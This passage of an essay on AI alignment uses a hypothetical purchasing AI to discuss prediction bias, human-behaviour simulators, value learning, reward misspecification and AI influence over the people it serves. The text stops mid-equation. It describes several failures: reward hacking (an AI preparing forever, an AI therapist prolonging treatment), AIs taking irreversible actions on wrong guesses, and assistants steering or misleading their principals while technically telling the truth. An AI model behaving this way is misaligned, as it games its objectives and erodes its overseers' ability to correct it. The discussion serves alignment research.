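The proposal with the highest prediction will usually be the one with the largest upward error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the largest of 100 will average about 2.5σ. With σ = 4 points, the AI will predict a score of about 70 for its chosen proposal, but the directors will give it 60. Picking the highest prediction creates this bias even when the individual predictions are unbiased.

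The expected overstatement grows slowly with the number of proposals examined, from about 1.5σ for ten to 3.9σ for 10,000. A faster AI can examine more proposals in the same hour, so it will tend to overestimate the one it selects by more.

Searching still helps if some proposals really are better than others. Suppose the true scores and the errors both have a standard deviation of σ. The proposal that looks best out of 100 will then appear to be about 3.5σ above the mean, and on average half of that advantage will be real. An AI that knows how reliable its predictions are can correct for this by halving the apparent advantage.

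The AI may not know what the directors would think, especially about unusual proposals. Suppose it compares 100 equally good proposals, of which 90 are familiar and ten are strange. Its predictions have a standard error of one point for the familiar proposals and five points for the strange ones. One of the strange proposals will get the highest predicted score about 97% of the time, so choosing the highest score favours the proposals the AI understands least. The simplest remedy is to ask the real directors about the winner before acting, since their opinion doesn't depend on the AI's error.

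### How well Centaur predicts choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes Centaur, a model built to predict human choices across many tasks. The researchers trained Meta's language model Llama further on records of 160 psychological experiments written out in plain language. The records contain more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people, in tasks such as picking between slot machines, choosing lotteries and memorising letters.

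For the main test, Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants from training. Centaur received the text of the experiment and a person's choices so far, and assigned a probability to each possible next choice. They compared it with the original Llama and with specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks, then tested it on experiments that differed from the training data. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the person's actual choice, converted from the average scores.

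| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people in familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A new story (magic carpets instead of spaceships) | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| A third option added to a two-option task | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | none available |

Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the familiar experiments. *Centaur* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that the model also did well on six further kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games. This is a real advance on earlier models, but it is still far from accurate enough for the committee argument. Someone who knew nothing about a choice between two options would give each one 50%, so a typical probability of 64% leaves most of the uncertainty in place. Some of that uncertainty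 may be noise in people's behaviour that no model could predict.

### What Centaur's critics found

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether Centaur was using the instructions at all by altering its input on the four tasks where it did best. In one version, they deleted the instructions and kept the description of what the person did. In another, they replaced the instructions with an order to choose the letter J every time. In a third, they removed everything except the sequence of choices.

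Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models on all four tasks when it had no instructions or was given the misleading order to always choose J. When given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial regularities, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. It did better with the original text, so it was using some of what it read. But a model that ignores an order like that might also overlook a contract clause that would have changed the board's mind.

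To predict a meeting, the AI also has to generate the whole discussion, not just the next move, so each remark depends on remarks it has already made up. Binz and colleagues tried something similar by feeding Centaur's own choices back to it. On a slot-machine task, it scored 54.1 points on average and people scored 52.8. However, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, a 2025 evaluation on three tasks, found that Centaur predicted people's next choices well but behaved systematically differently from people when left to run by itself.

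O'Grady (2025) reported in *Science* that critics had found Centaur could recall more digits and react faster than people can. According to the University of Bristol, the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues tested Centaur and also found its short-term memory and reaction times very different from people's. A simulated director with these faults would remember everything on page 40 of the supplier report, although the real director stopped reading at page six.

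Other critics object to calling Centaur a theory of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether similar behaviour shows that the model and the mind work alike. A purchasing AI doesn't need a theory of the mind if its predictions are right, but if a model reaches human answers by a different process, there is no obvious reason to expect it to keep reaching them when the situation changes. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes Centaur's simulated data as often difficult to distinguish from human data, yet still recommends that researchers keep calibrating any such simulator against new human results, which is close to what Bridgers asked for.

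### Simulating particular people

Differences between individual board members decide close votes. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and had a language model answer a long social survey as each of them would. The model matched about 69% of a person's answers, while participants who retook the survey two weeks later matched about 81% of their own. The model was therefore about 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers, though reports of the study often quote that figure without its baseline. A version given only basic facts such as age and sex reached about 71% on the same scale.

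In 2025, Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues gave the idea a harder test with "digital twins", language models that each imitate one survey respondent using that person's earlier answers. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* reports their 19 studies of people and their twins. The twins were about 75% accurate, but so were generic characters that had only demographic details. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

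These two results are consistent because when most people answer a question similarly, a twin can score well by giving the usual answer, even if it captures nothing distinctive about the person it represents. The correlation measures how well twins predict who will differ from the rest. A purchasing AI with twins like these might predict an easy vote correctly but be poor at predicting which of nine directors would cast the deciding vote in a close one.

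The language models in both studies are now old. Newer ones may do better, and could even match people's answers more often than people give the same answer twice. Suppose someone answers a yes-or-no question in their usual way 90% of the time. Two of their answers will agree only about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts the usual answer will be right 90% of the time. It will still miss the other 10% if the information it has about the person doesn't explain them. People may be more consistent about decisions they have thought hard about.

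### Sending doubtful cases to people

An imperfect predictor can save people time if it can identify which of its answers are doubtful. Jain and colleagues tested this idea on fact-checking. They had an AI and human raters judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate, and compared the results with high-quality human labels. The AI judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of judgements that agreed.

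The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of human raters was right 80.6% of the time. Jain and colleagues then used the AI's answer when its confidence was above 62% and the majority vote otherwise. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, although the majority vote decided only 280 of the 1,918 cases. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%.

The researchers also gave raters help with the difficult cases. Showing them only the search results and quotations the AI had found raised the combined accuracy to 91.3%. When raters saw the AI's verdict and reasoning, they relied on it too much and did worse on the cases it had got wrong. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and the fullest form of assistance reduced their accuracy.

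This experiment shows that asking people only about doubtful cases can work, but the AI has to be less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, and people have to do better than the AI on the cases it passes to them. The experiment doesn't test predictions of what people want, because a fact-checker's answer can be right or wrong whatever people think of it.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that these conditions are hard to meet more generally. They collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, covering topics including facts, reasoning, bias, deceptive AI behaviour and unsafe plans. Groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time and Anthropic's Sonnet model 65.3%. The groups and the model made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time.

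None of the methods they tried came close to this. They tested 260 combinations of questions, models and confidence measures, each with several rules for choosing between the human and AI answers. Even with the rule that turned out best for each combination, the result was on average 0.3 percentage points worse than using the better source alone. The true shortfall is probably somewhat larger, because picking the best rule afterwards tends to overstate a method's performance, just as picking the best-looking of 100 proposals tends to overstate that proposal's quality.

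People were also less useful as a check when they had assistance. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, unaided groups were right 36.7% of the time, while groups that first saw three candidate answers from Sonnet were right only 20.6% of the time, although their overall accuracy hardly changed. Shi and colleagues caution that they didn't design the comparison to establish cause and effect. Still, a board that wants to check its predictor would do well to vote before it sees the prediction.

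Their results also give a reason to keep asking people rather than a second AI. Sonnet and Gemini shared more mistakes with each other than either shared with the human groups. If two AIs agree about how the board would vote, it may be because they share a misconception about it.

### Familiar choices and unprecedented ones

The choices in these studies were at most new to the model, and nobody had to decide something that no human had ever considered. Binz and colleagues called logical reasoning an entirely new domain because they had left it out of Centaur's training, but people have long solved logic problems. Survey respondents likewise know what most survey questions are about.

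An AI can learn to predict familiar choices from past decisions. If the directors have renewed paper contracts 200 times, the AI can learn from the first 150 votes and test its predictions on the last 50. When a choice is unprecedented, the directors may not have a view yet. They would form one by talking to each other, looking into the facts and perhaps discovering that an old principle doesn't fit. The AI has no past votes of this kind to learn from, and the board can check its prediction only by holding the meeting that the prediction was meant to make unnecessary.

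Jain and colleagues think AI might become quite good at predicting what people would want in situations unlike its training data. But they think it is unlikely to work this out in completely new situations unless people remain involved. They base this on judgement and give no experiment to support it. Charlie's argument implies that a sufficiently capable AI could do it without people's involvement, because directors who face something new are still a physical system. Neither side has much evidence. Researchers could partly test the question by training a model only on records from before some new technology appeared, then measuring how well it predicts people's first decisions about that technology. This test would not cover the larger changes that a powerful AI might bring about.

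For now, it makes sense for the purchasing AI to act on its predictions for familiar orders and take unfamiliar ones to the board. The agents that Plaut and colleagues studied similarly ask for help when nothing similar is on record. If 10% of the AI's 168 weekly rounds are unfamiliar, the directors will have about 17 to consider. They can assess 20, which leaves time for three random checks of the routine predictions. If new suppliers, materials and rivals push the unfamiliar share up to 30%, the directors will have about 50 to consider and no time for random checks.

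## Learning human values before acting

The purchasing AI faces 50 unfamiliar rounds a week and the board can assess only 20, so the AI has to settle the rest itself or leave them undone. It would do better if it already knew what the directors value and how those values apply to cases they have never discussed. Armstrong thinks a powerful AI can't be safe without this knowledge, whether or not people have time to answer its questions.

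### Why "large" and "dangerous" depend on values

Armstrong argued against a plan in which researchers first learn to make a powerful AI do any limited task safely, and only then give it human values. Yudkowsky's example of such a task is to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without killing everyone on Earth as a side effect. Once an AI could do limited tasks safely, its makers might tell it to work out what moral philosophers would conclude after a thousand years of thought, and to act on that.

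Armstrong doubts that an AI could do the strawberry task safely without already knowing human values:

1. A powerful AI that nobody has sealed off affects the world. It may order supplies, for instance, and people may change their plans because they know it exists.
2. People don't want these effects to be large or dangerous.
3. "Large" and "dangerous" have no purely physical definition. They depend on what people care about.
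4. The AI therefore needs to know human values to judge its side effects, even in situations nobody has met, if only so that it can avoid those situations.

To support the third step, he imagines an AI that finds its work has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human would move far less mass than that, so an AI that tried to disturb as little matter as possible might kill everyone to correct the orbits. People hardly care about the orbits, but they care a great deal about survival, property and who gets to use a new technology. If the AI copies its strawberry with swarms of tiny robots, it has to decide who may use them afterwards.

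One commenter pointed out that greater foresight makes the AI's problem harder. A person who wants to knock an apple off a table can switch on a fan without thinking about the weather, but an AI might foresee that running the fan will also steer a hurricane towards a city. Someone replied, agreeing but suggesting that people would hardly mind if the same weather arrived six days late. The AI therefore has to know which features of the weather matter to people before it can ignore a change.

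### Shah's personal assistant

Shah agreed that any realistic safe AI would know something about human values, but he thought this was a weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already knew a great deal about them, possibly more than he did. He saw no need to build in all human values, including how they apply to exotic philosophical cases. An AI could do what a well-motivated person would do in a similar job, which takes some knowledge of the employer's values but not an extraordinary amount.

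Another participant described two instructions that an employer, Alice, might give an assistant. In the first, she asks for as much help as possible, but tells the assistant to be very sure to avoid anything she would find catastrophic, and to do nothing when in doubt. In the second, she asks the assistant to turn her preferences into a formula that covers every possible situation, however bizarre, and to maximise it. The participant thought a person could follow the first instruction quite reliably, but that the second was very hard to follow and a single mistake in the formula could be disastrous.

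Armstrong replied that an AI would need so much knowledge to recognise an acceptable side effect that little would remain to be learned. The participant disagreed, arguing that an AI could learn what people generally accept by watching many videos, and its designers would then have to make it want to stay within those norms. More complicated norms would require more videos but no more work from the designers. One person's exact preferences, including their oddities, would take much more work.

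The remaining hard cases that Shah dismissed as rare, unimportant or suitable for a human to decide were those where a competent AI fails because it doesn't know what people want. In one of his examples, an AI is unsure whether someone would rather explore space or stay on Earth. It guesses "Earth" and takes irreversible steps that keep the person there.

### The assistant in a fast-moving world

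An AI that acts more often will meet rare cases more often. If one decision in 10,000 is hard in this way, the purchasing AI will meet one about every 14 months at its present 168 rounds a week. If it ran a round every minute, it would meet one about every week. New technologies and rivals would probably also raise the share of hard cases.

Handing these cases to a human works only if the human can answer in time. Alice's assistant can do nothing instead, but only while that is safe. The participant who described Alice stated this limit and made people responsible for keeping such an AI away from jobs that need fast decisions, such as driving a car or running the electric grid. This restriction is serious when competitors are changing the market, because the purchasing AI's arrangements get worse while it does nothing. Shah's rule for emergencies was to act on the best guess about what people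 would prefer. If the guess is wrong and the act is irreversible, the result is the failure in his example about staying on Earth.

Wei Dai described a case in which competition creates the time pressure. Many AIs merge to coordinate better, and the merged AI's goal is a weighted average of their goals. Anyone who can't state their values as a formula has to stay out and may fall behind economically or militarily. Shah hoped AIs would find other ways to cooperate. For example, people could get points in proportion to their resources and spend them on the decisions they cared about most. Dai expected the least cautious people to merge first and perhaps force everyone else to follow, and Shah agreed this was plausible. Shah also agreed that people who are unsure what they value are open to more kinds of threat, and that full knowledge of human values would help with this.

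Shah is right that Armstrong's argument doesn't show that an AI needs to learn all human values in advance. But the less time people have to answer, the more the AI needs to know before it starts. It has to act acceptably until an answer arrives, and how much it needs to know to do so depends on how long it must wait and how much harm it could do in that time.

### What people would want on reflection

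To build an AI that needs no human feedback after launch, designers would first have to solve several problems. They would need a way to tell people's values from their mistakes, a rule for extending those values to new situations, a way to combine the values of people who disagree, and a way to check the result. This would take time, so people would wait for the AI to launch instead of waiting for each decision, while other developers' AIs kept changing the world.

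In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) made the best-known proposal of this kind. He proposed that a friendly AI's objective be to act on people's coherent extrapolated volition, meaning the wishes they would have if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they hope to be, and had grown up together for longer. Tarleton (2010), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that designers would build a system to discover what goals people would want after reflection, rather than having to choose a moral theory and program it in.

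LessWrong (2023) illustrates extrapolation with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond but picks the wrong box. Someone who knows that the diamond is in box B can predict that Fred would choose it if he knew too, and conclude that he really wants box B. The full proposal extends this from one missing fact to everything people don't know or haven't thought through. The AI would repeat the prediction for humanity as a whole, find where people's desires converge, and derive its own goal from those desires.

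Coherent extrapolated volition differs from predicting a vote. The purchasing AI might predict that the directors will sign a contract on Monday, but that they would refuse if they understood the supplier's accounts and had a year to think. Under this approach, it would act on the predicted refusal. Nobody can check that prediction by asking the directors, because the wiser, better-informed versions of them don't exist. And as the off-switch game showed, an AI that was sure it had the right answer would have no reason to defer to the real directors.

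An older version of the encyclopedia entry, LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, lists two main problems. First, the procedure is extremely hard to carry out, and writing it with ordinary programming skills would be "a thousand lightyears beyond hopeless". Second, people's values may not converge. If, after ideal reflection, all nine directors would reject forced labour, but five would put workers' jobs before low prices and four would do the reverse, the procedure would rule out forced labour but leave most purchasing decisions unresolved.

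Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, because he thought he had confused a process for starting an AI with a description of a good place to live. Some later writers have dropped the assumption that people would converge. *Positive Alignment* (2026) shares the aim of helping people flourish but doesn't assume that flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. Its target is a "messier" collection of people and organisations with many different goals, and that target keeps changing.

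### Armstrong's research agenda

*Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* summarises his attempt to build up a person's values from "partial preferences", simple comparisons that the person makes while picturing a particular situation. For example, a director who says she prefers a local supplier may be picturing lorries stuck at a border. The AI translates each comparison into its own model of the world. It then combines them into a single utility function over whole histories of the world, starting with the most general preferences about how to settle conflicts between the others.

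The commenter liked the plan better than most others but doubted that humans could design all its parts by hand. The commenter worried especially about preferences about other preferences, because people often say things about them that would be disastrous if an AI carried them out. The commenter also thought an AI must describe people at the right level of detail. Today, a person who wants to be healthy and a person who wants to keep their organs as they are would choose much the same treatment. With better technology, the first might happily become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. If an AI had recorded the first person's wish as a wish to keep their organs as they are, it would then refuse on their behalf.

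In the replies, the author used binary numbers to explain why new situations are a separate problem. Suppose a program learns from examples to write the numbers 0 to 20 in binary, which takes up to five digits. It might manage 21, which also has five, but it will probably fail on 33, which has six, unless it has learned the rule behind the examples. A commenter replied that an AI needn't extend human values perfectly to new situations if it can tell when its model may not apply and ask for clarification. The author answered that people's judgement becomes unreliable in strange situations too.

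### Extending concepts to new situations

By 2022, Armstrong was working on this second problem, which he called concept extrapolation. He described a small test of it on the AXRP podcast. An AI gets pictures of smiling people with the word "happy" printed on them and pictures of unsmiling people with the word "sad". Its reward depends on whether a picture is happy. The face and the word always agree, so the AI doesn't need to choose between them. Later it becomes able to print "happy" on an unsmiling face, and then it matters whether the reward was about the face or the word.

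Armstrong wants the AI to notice when the two features no longer occur together and to produce several candidates for what its reward might mean. He thinks that getting the right meaning onto this list solves most of the problem, and that many machine-learning systems fail because they consider only one. The purchasing AI could face the same problem with "reliable supplier". For years, the firms that delivered on time may also have dealt honestly with the company. If the firms then hand their deliveries to an AI, a dishonest firm can be as punctual as any other, and the purchasing AI can't tell from old records which quality the directors cared about.

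People can choose between the candidates, but Armstrong calls this a stopgap for current systems. He suggests that the AI could also be cautious and look for actions that do reasonably well on every candidate. One method adds up the logarithms of the candidates' scores. Suppose the AI has ten units of money to spend on two possible meanings of "support our suppliers", protecting the firms or protecting their workers. Each unit does twice as much good for the firms, so spending a on them and b on the workers gives

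plain total = 2a + b

cautious total = log(2a) + log(b).

The plain total is highest when all ten units go to the firms. The cautious total is highest when the firms and the workers each get five, because the logarithm falls steeply as either amount approaches zero. If the directors turn out to have meant the workers, the workers will still have received five units.

An AI can apply this method without waiting for anyone, so it is attractive when the world changes quickly. But Armstrong acknowledged that it fails if the candidate meanings are direct opposites, since whatever satisfies one then harms the other, and he called it a placeholder rather than a complete method. It also fails if the right meaning is missing from the list.

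He doesn't believe people have a complete set of true values waiting to be found. He compares extrapolating human values to the history of legal equality. The American founders wrote that all men were created equal without intending women to vote, but later generations extended the principle to them. He thinks such successes show that extrapolation is possible, though other attempts have failed, and that researchers need experiments to find out when it works.

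Armstrong has a further answer to Shah, which is that he also regards corrigibility as an extrapolated concept, based on the well-intentioned assistant. All our examples of good assistants are human, so someone has to work out what a good assistant would do if it could outthink its employer and foresee that a fan would cause a hurricane.

### Why unlimited data is not enough

An AI that learns human values before acting has to infer them from evidence. In an essay that Shah included in his sequence on value learning, Christiano asked how hard this would be with perfect evidence and unlimited computing power. He imagined having a table that lists what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and using it to find any reasonable approximation of what that person wants. He called this the easy goal inference problem and thought it was still far from solved.

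The table predicts everything the person will do, so an AI that follows it exactly will copy the person's mistakes and do no better than they would. To do better, it needs to know which choices were mistakes, so Christiano considered the account of human error the main part of the problem. Existing accounts were very simple. Some assumed that people choose at random but lean towards better actions.

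Researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a more accurate prediction of a bad decision doesn't show that the decision is bad. Asking what the human brain is really trying to achieve doesn't help either. Christiano thought the most likely principled answer was something like "reproductive success", which isn't what anyone wants from the AI. He thought this kind of inference worked well enough in narrow domains such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

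Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a proof. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. The behaviour π is the result of applying the planner to the reward function:

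π = p(R).

The AI can observe a human's behaviour (π) but not the planner (p) or the reward function (R) behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

Suppose the board always pays extra to avoid forced labour, and buys from the first supplier on the list when a meeting runs late. All of these explanations fit its record perfectly:

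| What the directors want | How they choose | What an AI serving them would do |
|---|---|---|
| Low prices without forced labour | Well, except late in meetings | Buy as they do, without the late mistakes |
| Nothing at all | By fixed habit | Anything, since no outcome is better |
| To make exactly the choices they make | Perfectly | Copy them, mistakes included |
| To avoid exactly the choices they make | As badly as possible | Always do something else |
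| High prices and forced labour | Backwards, except late in meetings | Seek out forced labour |

More observations can't help, because every explanation predicts the same behaviour in every situation. Scientists often break such ties by choosing the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and show that choosing the simplest one fails too. Suppose a program needs 1,000 lines to reproduce the board's choices. The second, third and fourth explanations in the table add only a few lines to that program. The sensible explanation may need another 300 to describe when and how strongly each bias affects the directors. The last explanation reverses both the sensible goals and the way the directors pursue them, so it needs only a few more lines than the sensible one.

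The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a contrived one the sensible explanation could be the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are long is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence about biases. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full explanation of the buyers' behavior would have to include that difference.

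People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone, and that designers have to give an AI some of these "normative assumptions". For example, an AI might assume that if a director calls last night's purchase a mistake after resting, it probably was one. Language models can learn from human writing how people usually make such judgements, but designers still have to decide that the AI should rely on them.

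Ongoing feedback doesn't avoid this problem, because people's answers and corrections are behaviour too. An AI that used the last explanation in the table would take every correction to mean its opposite. So before the AI starts to act, designers who plan to rely on feedback need to decide at least how it should interpret that feedback.

### Confusing means with ends

Even if designers choose sensible assumptions, the AI may learn a slightly wrong reward function. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, studied one common error, which is mistaking a means for an end. For example, Alice may choose vegetables over ice cream because she enjoys them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she enjoys them, her AI assistant should cook them more often. If she eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream, but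 an assistant that thinks she wants vegetables for their own sake would cook more of them instead.

Their model has three states, which could represent a company's work on new products. Ordinary trading is worth 0 per step. If the AI looks for a chance to develop a product, it finds one with probability ε in each step. It must then spend a step preparing, which is worth −1, before a launch worth M. After the launch, it returns to ordinary trading. The AI can also keep preparing indefinitely.

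In the paper's illustration, M is 20 and ε is 1/15. The AI waits 15 steps on average, prepares for one and launches in the next, so it earns 19 points every 17 steps. Suppose the AI has learned that preparation is worth +2, because people always seemed pleased to see it prepare.

| What the AI does | True average per step | Average under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| Prepares, launches and starts again | 1.12 | 1.29 |
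| Prepares forever | −1 | 2 |
| Stays in ordinary trading | 0 | 0 |

The AI will prepare forever, which is the worst thing it can do in this model. It learned the correct value of a launch, but launches are rare, and it can collect the false reward for preparation at every step.

Marklund and colleagues express the error as a mixture:

learned reward = (1 − β)r + βV.

Here r is what people want for its own sake, V is how good a state is when its future benefits are included, and β is the degree of confusion between the two. They prove that for any fixed β above zero, the AI will choose the worst behaviour if M is large enough and ε is small enough. By their equations, the threshold for β is about 13% when M = 20 and ε = 1/15, and about 0.2% when a launch is worth 1,000 and the chance of finding an opportunity is one in 1,000. This is another reason to doubt Russell's reassurance about an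 AI whose goal is only 0.1% different from the right one.

A standard method of learning from human choices can produce this confusion because it assumes that people compare two short clips of behaviour only by the rewards within them, when people also consider where each clip is leading. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps with this in mind, the method learns V instead of r, even with unlimited data. The AI in the model then prepares forever if M is more than about 1.08. Longer clips reduce the confusion but don't remove it.

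Something similar happened when other researchers trained an agent to play the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key to finish the level, but it stayed at the top of the ladder, where the learned reward was high, and never fetched the key. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who wash their hands compulsively. Treatment starts with resisting the urge for perhaps a minute and builds up to longer periods. If the AI has learned to value each short success, it may keep asking patients to resist for only a minute, because a cured patient leaves and provides no more successes.

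Marklund and colleagues caution that the proof covers only the three-state model, and that real learned rewards probably won't be such neat mixtures. They expect a well-meaning company to notice and correct the therapist, but the AI might then find some other means. Each correction takes time for assessment, and a patient who succeeds every week may seem to be doing well for months.

### What to settle in advance

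Designers can combine some advance learning with later feedback. *Position* (2026) proposes a fixed minimum of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness, and leaves room above it for people's differing values. Coherent extrapolated volition already presupposes accuracy and competence, because working out what people would want if they knew more requires getting the facts right. It doesn't presuppose honesty, since an AI might conclude that wiser people would approve of some well-meant deception. The fixed minimum would still forbid the AI from deceiving anyone.

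This minimum isn't enough for a fast-moving AI. The purchasing AI could be accurate, honest, competent and law-abiding and still put the valve maker out of business. Its designers would have to decide in advance which harms it must not risk while the directors are still deciding. Answers can take up to nine days on the board's weekly schedule, so the AI needs a rule about suppliers that could close in that time. It doesn't need one for the paper contract, which it can reverse within the hour. The designers also need to decide how the AI should interpret corrections, because it can't safely learn that from the corrections themselves.

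The result about means and ends is a reason to write these rules as limits rather than extra rewards. If the AI earns points for auditing suppliers, it may keep auditing them forever. If the rule only forbids signing a large contract without an audit, the AI gains nothing by repeating the audit.

The directors can leave the balance between jobs and prices, new meanings of "reliable", and untried plans to later feedback. Until they answer, the AI could keep to actions that are acceptable under every likely meaning. A commenter on Christiano's essay similarly suggested that when a person's preferences are unclear, the default should be to protect their ability to choose, even if this predictably gives them less of what they want. The AI could, for example, order just enough from the valve maker to keep it open until the board meets.

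The directors would also need a way to amend the fixed rules. A ban on forced labour that they wrote with factories in mind may not cover a supplier that recruits workers through three other firms. The AI could apply the strictest reading of the ban until the board decided what it should mean.

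## When the AI changes the values it is learning

By the time the board decides what its ban on forced labour should mean, the directors may have spent two years reading the purchasing AI's reports. The AI chose which suppliers to describe at length and which complaints to mention first. If those choices have made the directors less troubled by forced labour, their decision will partly reflect the AI's influence.

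Waiting for people's feedback, predicting their decisions and learning their values in advance all assume that those values are settled. An AI that waits for feedback may get it from people it has already influenced. An AI that predicts decisions will be right more often if its reports make people easier to predict. An AI that learned people's values in advance must either keep serving the old values after people change or adopt new ones that it helped produce.

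This can happen without bad intentions. In the earlier model, drift is the gap between what the AI does and what people want. The gap closes if the AI changes its conduct or if people come to want what the AI was already doing. A board that checks only whether it is satisfied can't tell which happened. The no-influence condition that Christiano and Armstrong discussed would stop an AI from steering its own estimate of people's wishes, but it doesn't determine what the AI should do once the wishes themselves have changed.

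### The valet and the will

In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, is about to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire asks for the family photograph albums to help him decide. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could ruin one grandnephew's chances by putting the wrong pictures on top. A good valet would bring a representative selection or, better still, ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose photographs relevant to that.

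In a harder version of Armstrong's case, the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows that he also values flattery and would admit it after gentle coaxing. It isn't clear whether the valet should coax him. In another version, the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he is seriously mistaken about what he was like then. The valet could try to leave control with the billionaire as he is now, as he used to be, or as he believes he used to be, and each of the three might write a different will.

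In the last version, the billionaire wants to give his money to a good charity and asks the valet to teach him what makes a charity good. The valet could talk about administrative costs, tell moving stories, or emphasise health, animals or people close to home. All of these fit the billionaire's vague ideas about charity, and each would leave him caring about something different.

Designers could forbid methods such as lies, threats and slanted information, and Armstrong thinks an AI could plausibly learn to avoid them from examples. But he considers such a list pointless if the AI can talk anyone into anything in an hour of pleasant conversation. He concludes that designers have to judge influence by its outcome, comparing where a person ends up with where they ideally should have. This requires knowing the person's true values, and once an AI knows those, corrigibility adds little. He still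 expects moderate forms of corrigibility to be useful on the way to safe AI.

The charity case supports this conclusion much better than the photographs do. With the photographs, the valet can ask the billionaire what he wants to judge by and get a usable answer, but in the charity case the billionaire wants the valet to help him find that answer.

### Asking the AI what it is trying to do

Christiano disagreed in the comments under Armstrong's post. He thought people could judge influence by its aim, without knowing what values the person ought to end up with. His test has two parts. The first is whether the person would approve of being influenced in this way. Christiano would say no if asked whether he wanted his AI to try to make him value something without his knowledge, however pleasant the conversation. The second is whether the AI reveals its aim when asked. If it says it is trying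 to change his beliefs, he can tell it to stop, and a corrigible AI will.

The AI could lie, but Christiano expected that if he kept asking related questions, he would notice inconsistencies unless the AI told more and more lies to cover the first. Repeated questioning should therefore separate an AI that behaves corrigibly from one that works hard to deceive its user. He liked the test because he saw no unclear cases between the two.

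Armstrong thought this was a better version of corrigibility than he had seen before, but he doubted that it helped much when the AI has to work out the person's preferences, as in the charity case. He was also concerned that it relies on the AI's answers to inform the person, since true answers can mislead. He pointed out that a valet who is rigging his employer's will could say, without lying, that he is helping his employer to write it as well as he can, as his instructions require.

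Shah defended the appeal to motives. He thought almost any of the valet's approaches to the charity question would be acceptable if the valet had no ulterior motive. An AI may be corrigible if it raises administrative costs because it has noticed how frugal the billionaire is, but not if it steers him towards them because they make charities easier for it to compare. Ideally, the AI would describe the arguments that might convince him and ask which way of being convinced he would endorse. Shah admitted that motives are hard to test.

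Christiano's test excludes the self-serving valet. But two honest valets could both pass it and still leave the billionaire with different values, one because he began with costs and the other because he began with animals.

### The original person or the current one

Wei Dai described a case that falls between honesty and deception. An AI sincerely tells its user that he may be wrong not to value something, and offers to go through the arguments for and against. However, it gives some kinds of argument too much weight, and its efforts to make the arguments easy to understand also make them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as he likes, receive honest answers, and still come away with a mistaken value.

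Dai then took up Armstrong's question of whom the AI should be corrigible to. Christiano had argued that a roughly corrigible AI tends to improve, because its user notices errors and it accepts correction. If the AI answers to the original user, with the values he had at the start, no one corrects it once he has changed his mind, because he no longer sees the errors. If it answers to the current user, he can keep correcting it, but the AI may have changed the standards he uses. Christiano chose the current user. He wanted the AI to influence people's values only in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected without it.

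Dai replied that small mistakes about how a user wants to change could snowball, with nothing to pull the user's values back. To illustrate with an example not from their exchange, suppose a company's directors would pay 12% above the lowest price for a supplier that treats its workers well. The purchasing AI's weekly reports slightly overemphasize price, which lowers the premium they would pay by 0.1 percentage points a week. Each week, the AI's orders are within 0.1 points of what the directors want at the time, so they find nothing to correct. After two years, the premium has fallen by 10.4 points, to 1.6%.

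A force pulling the directors back would change this. Let v be their current figure, v₀ the original one, b the weekly push and λ the share of the gap that closes each week. Then

next week's v = v − b + λ(v₀ − v),

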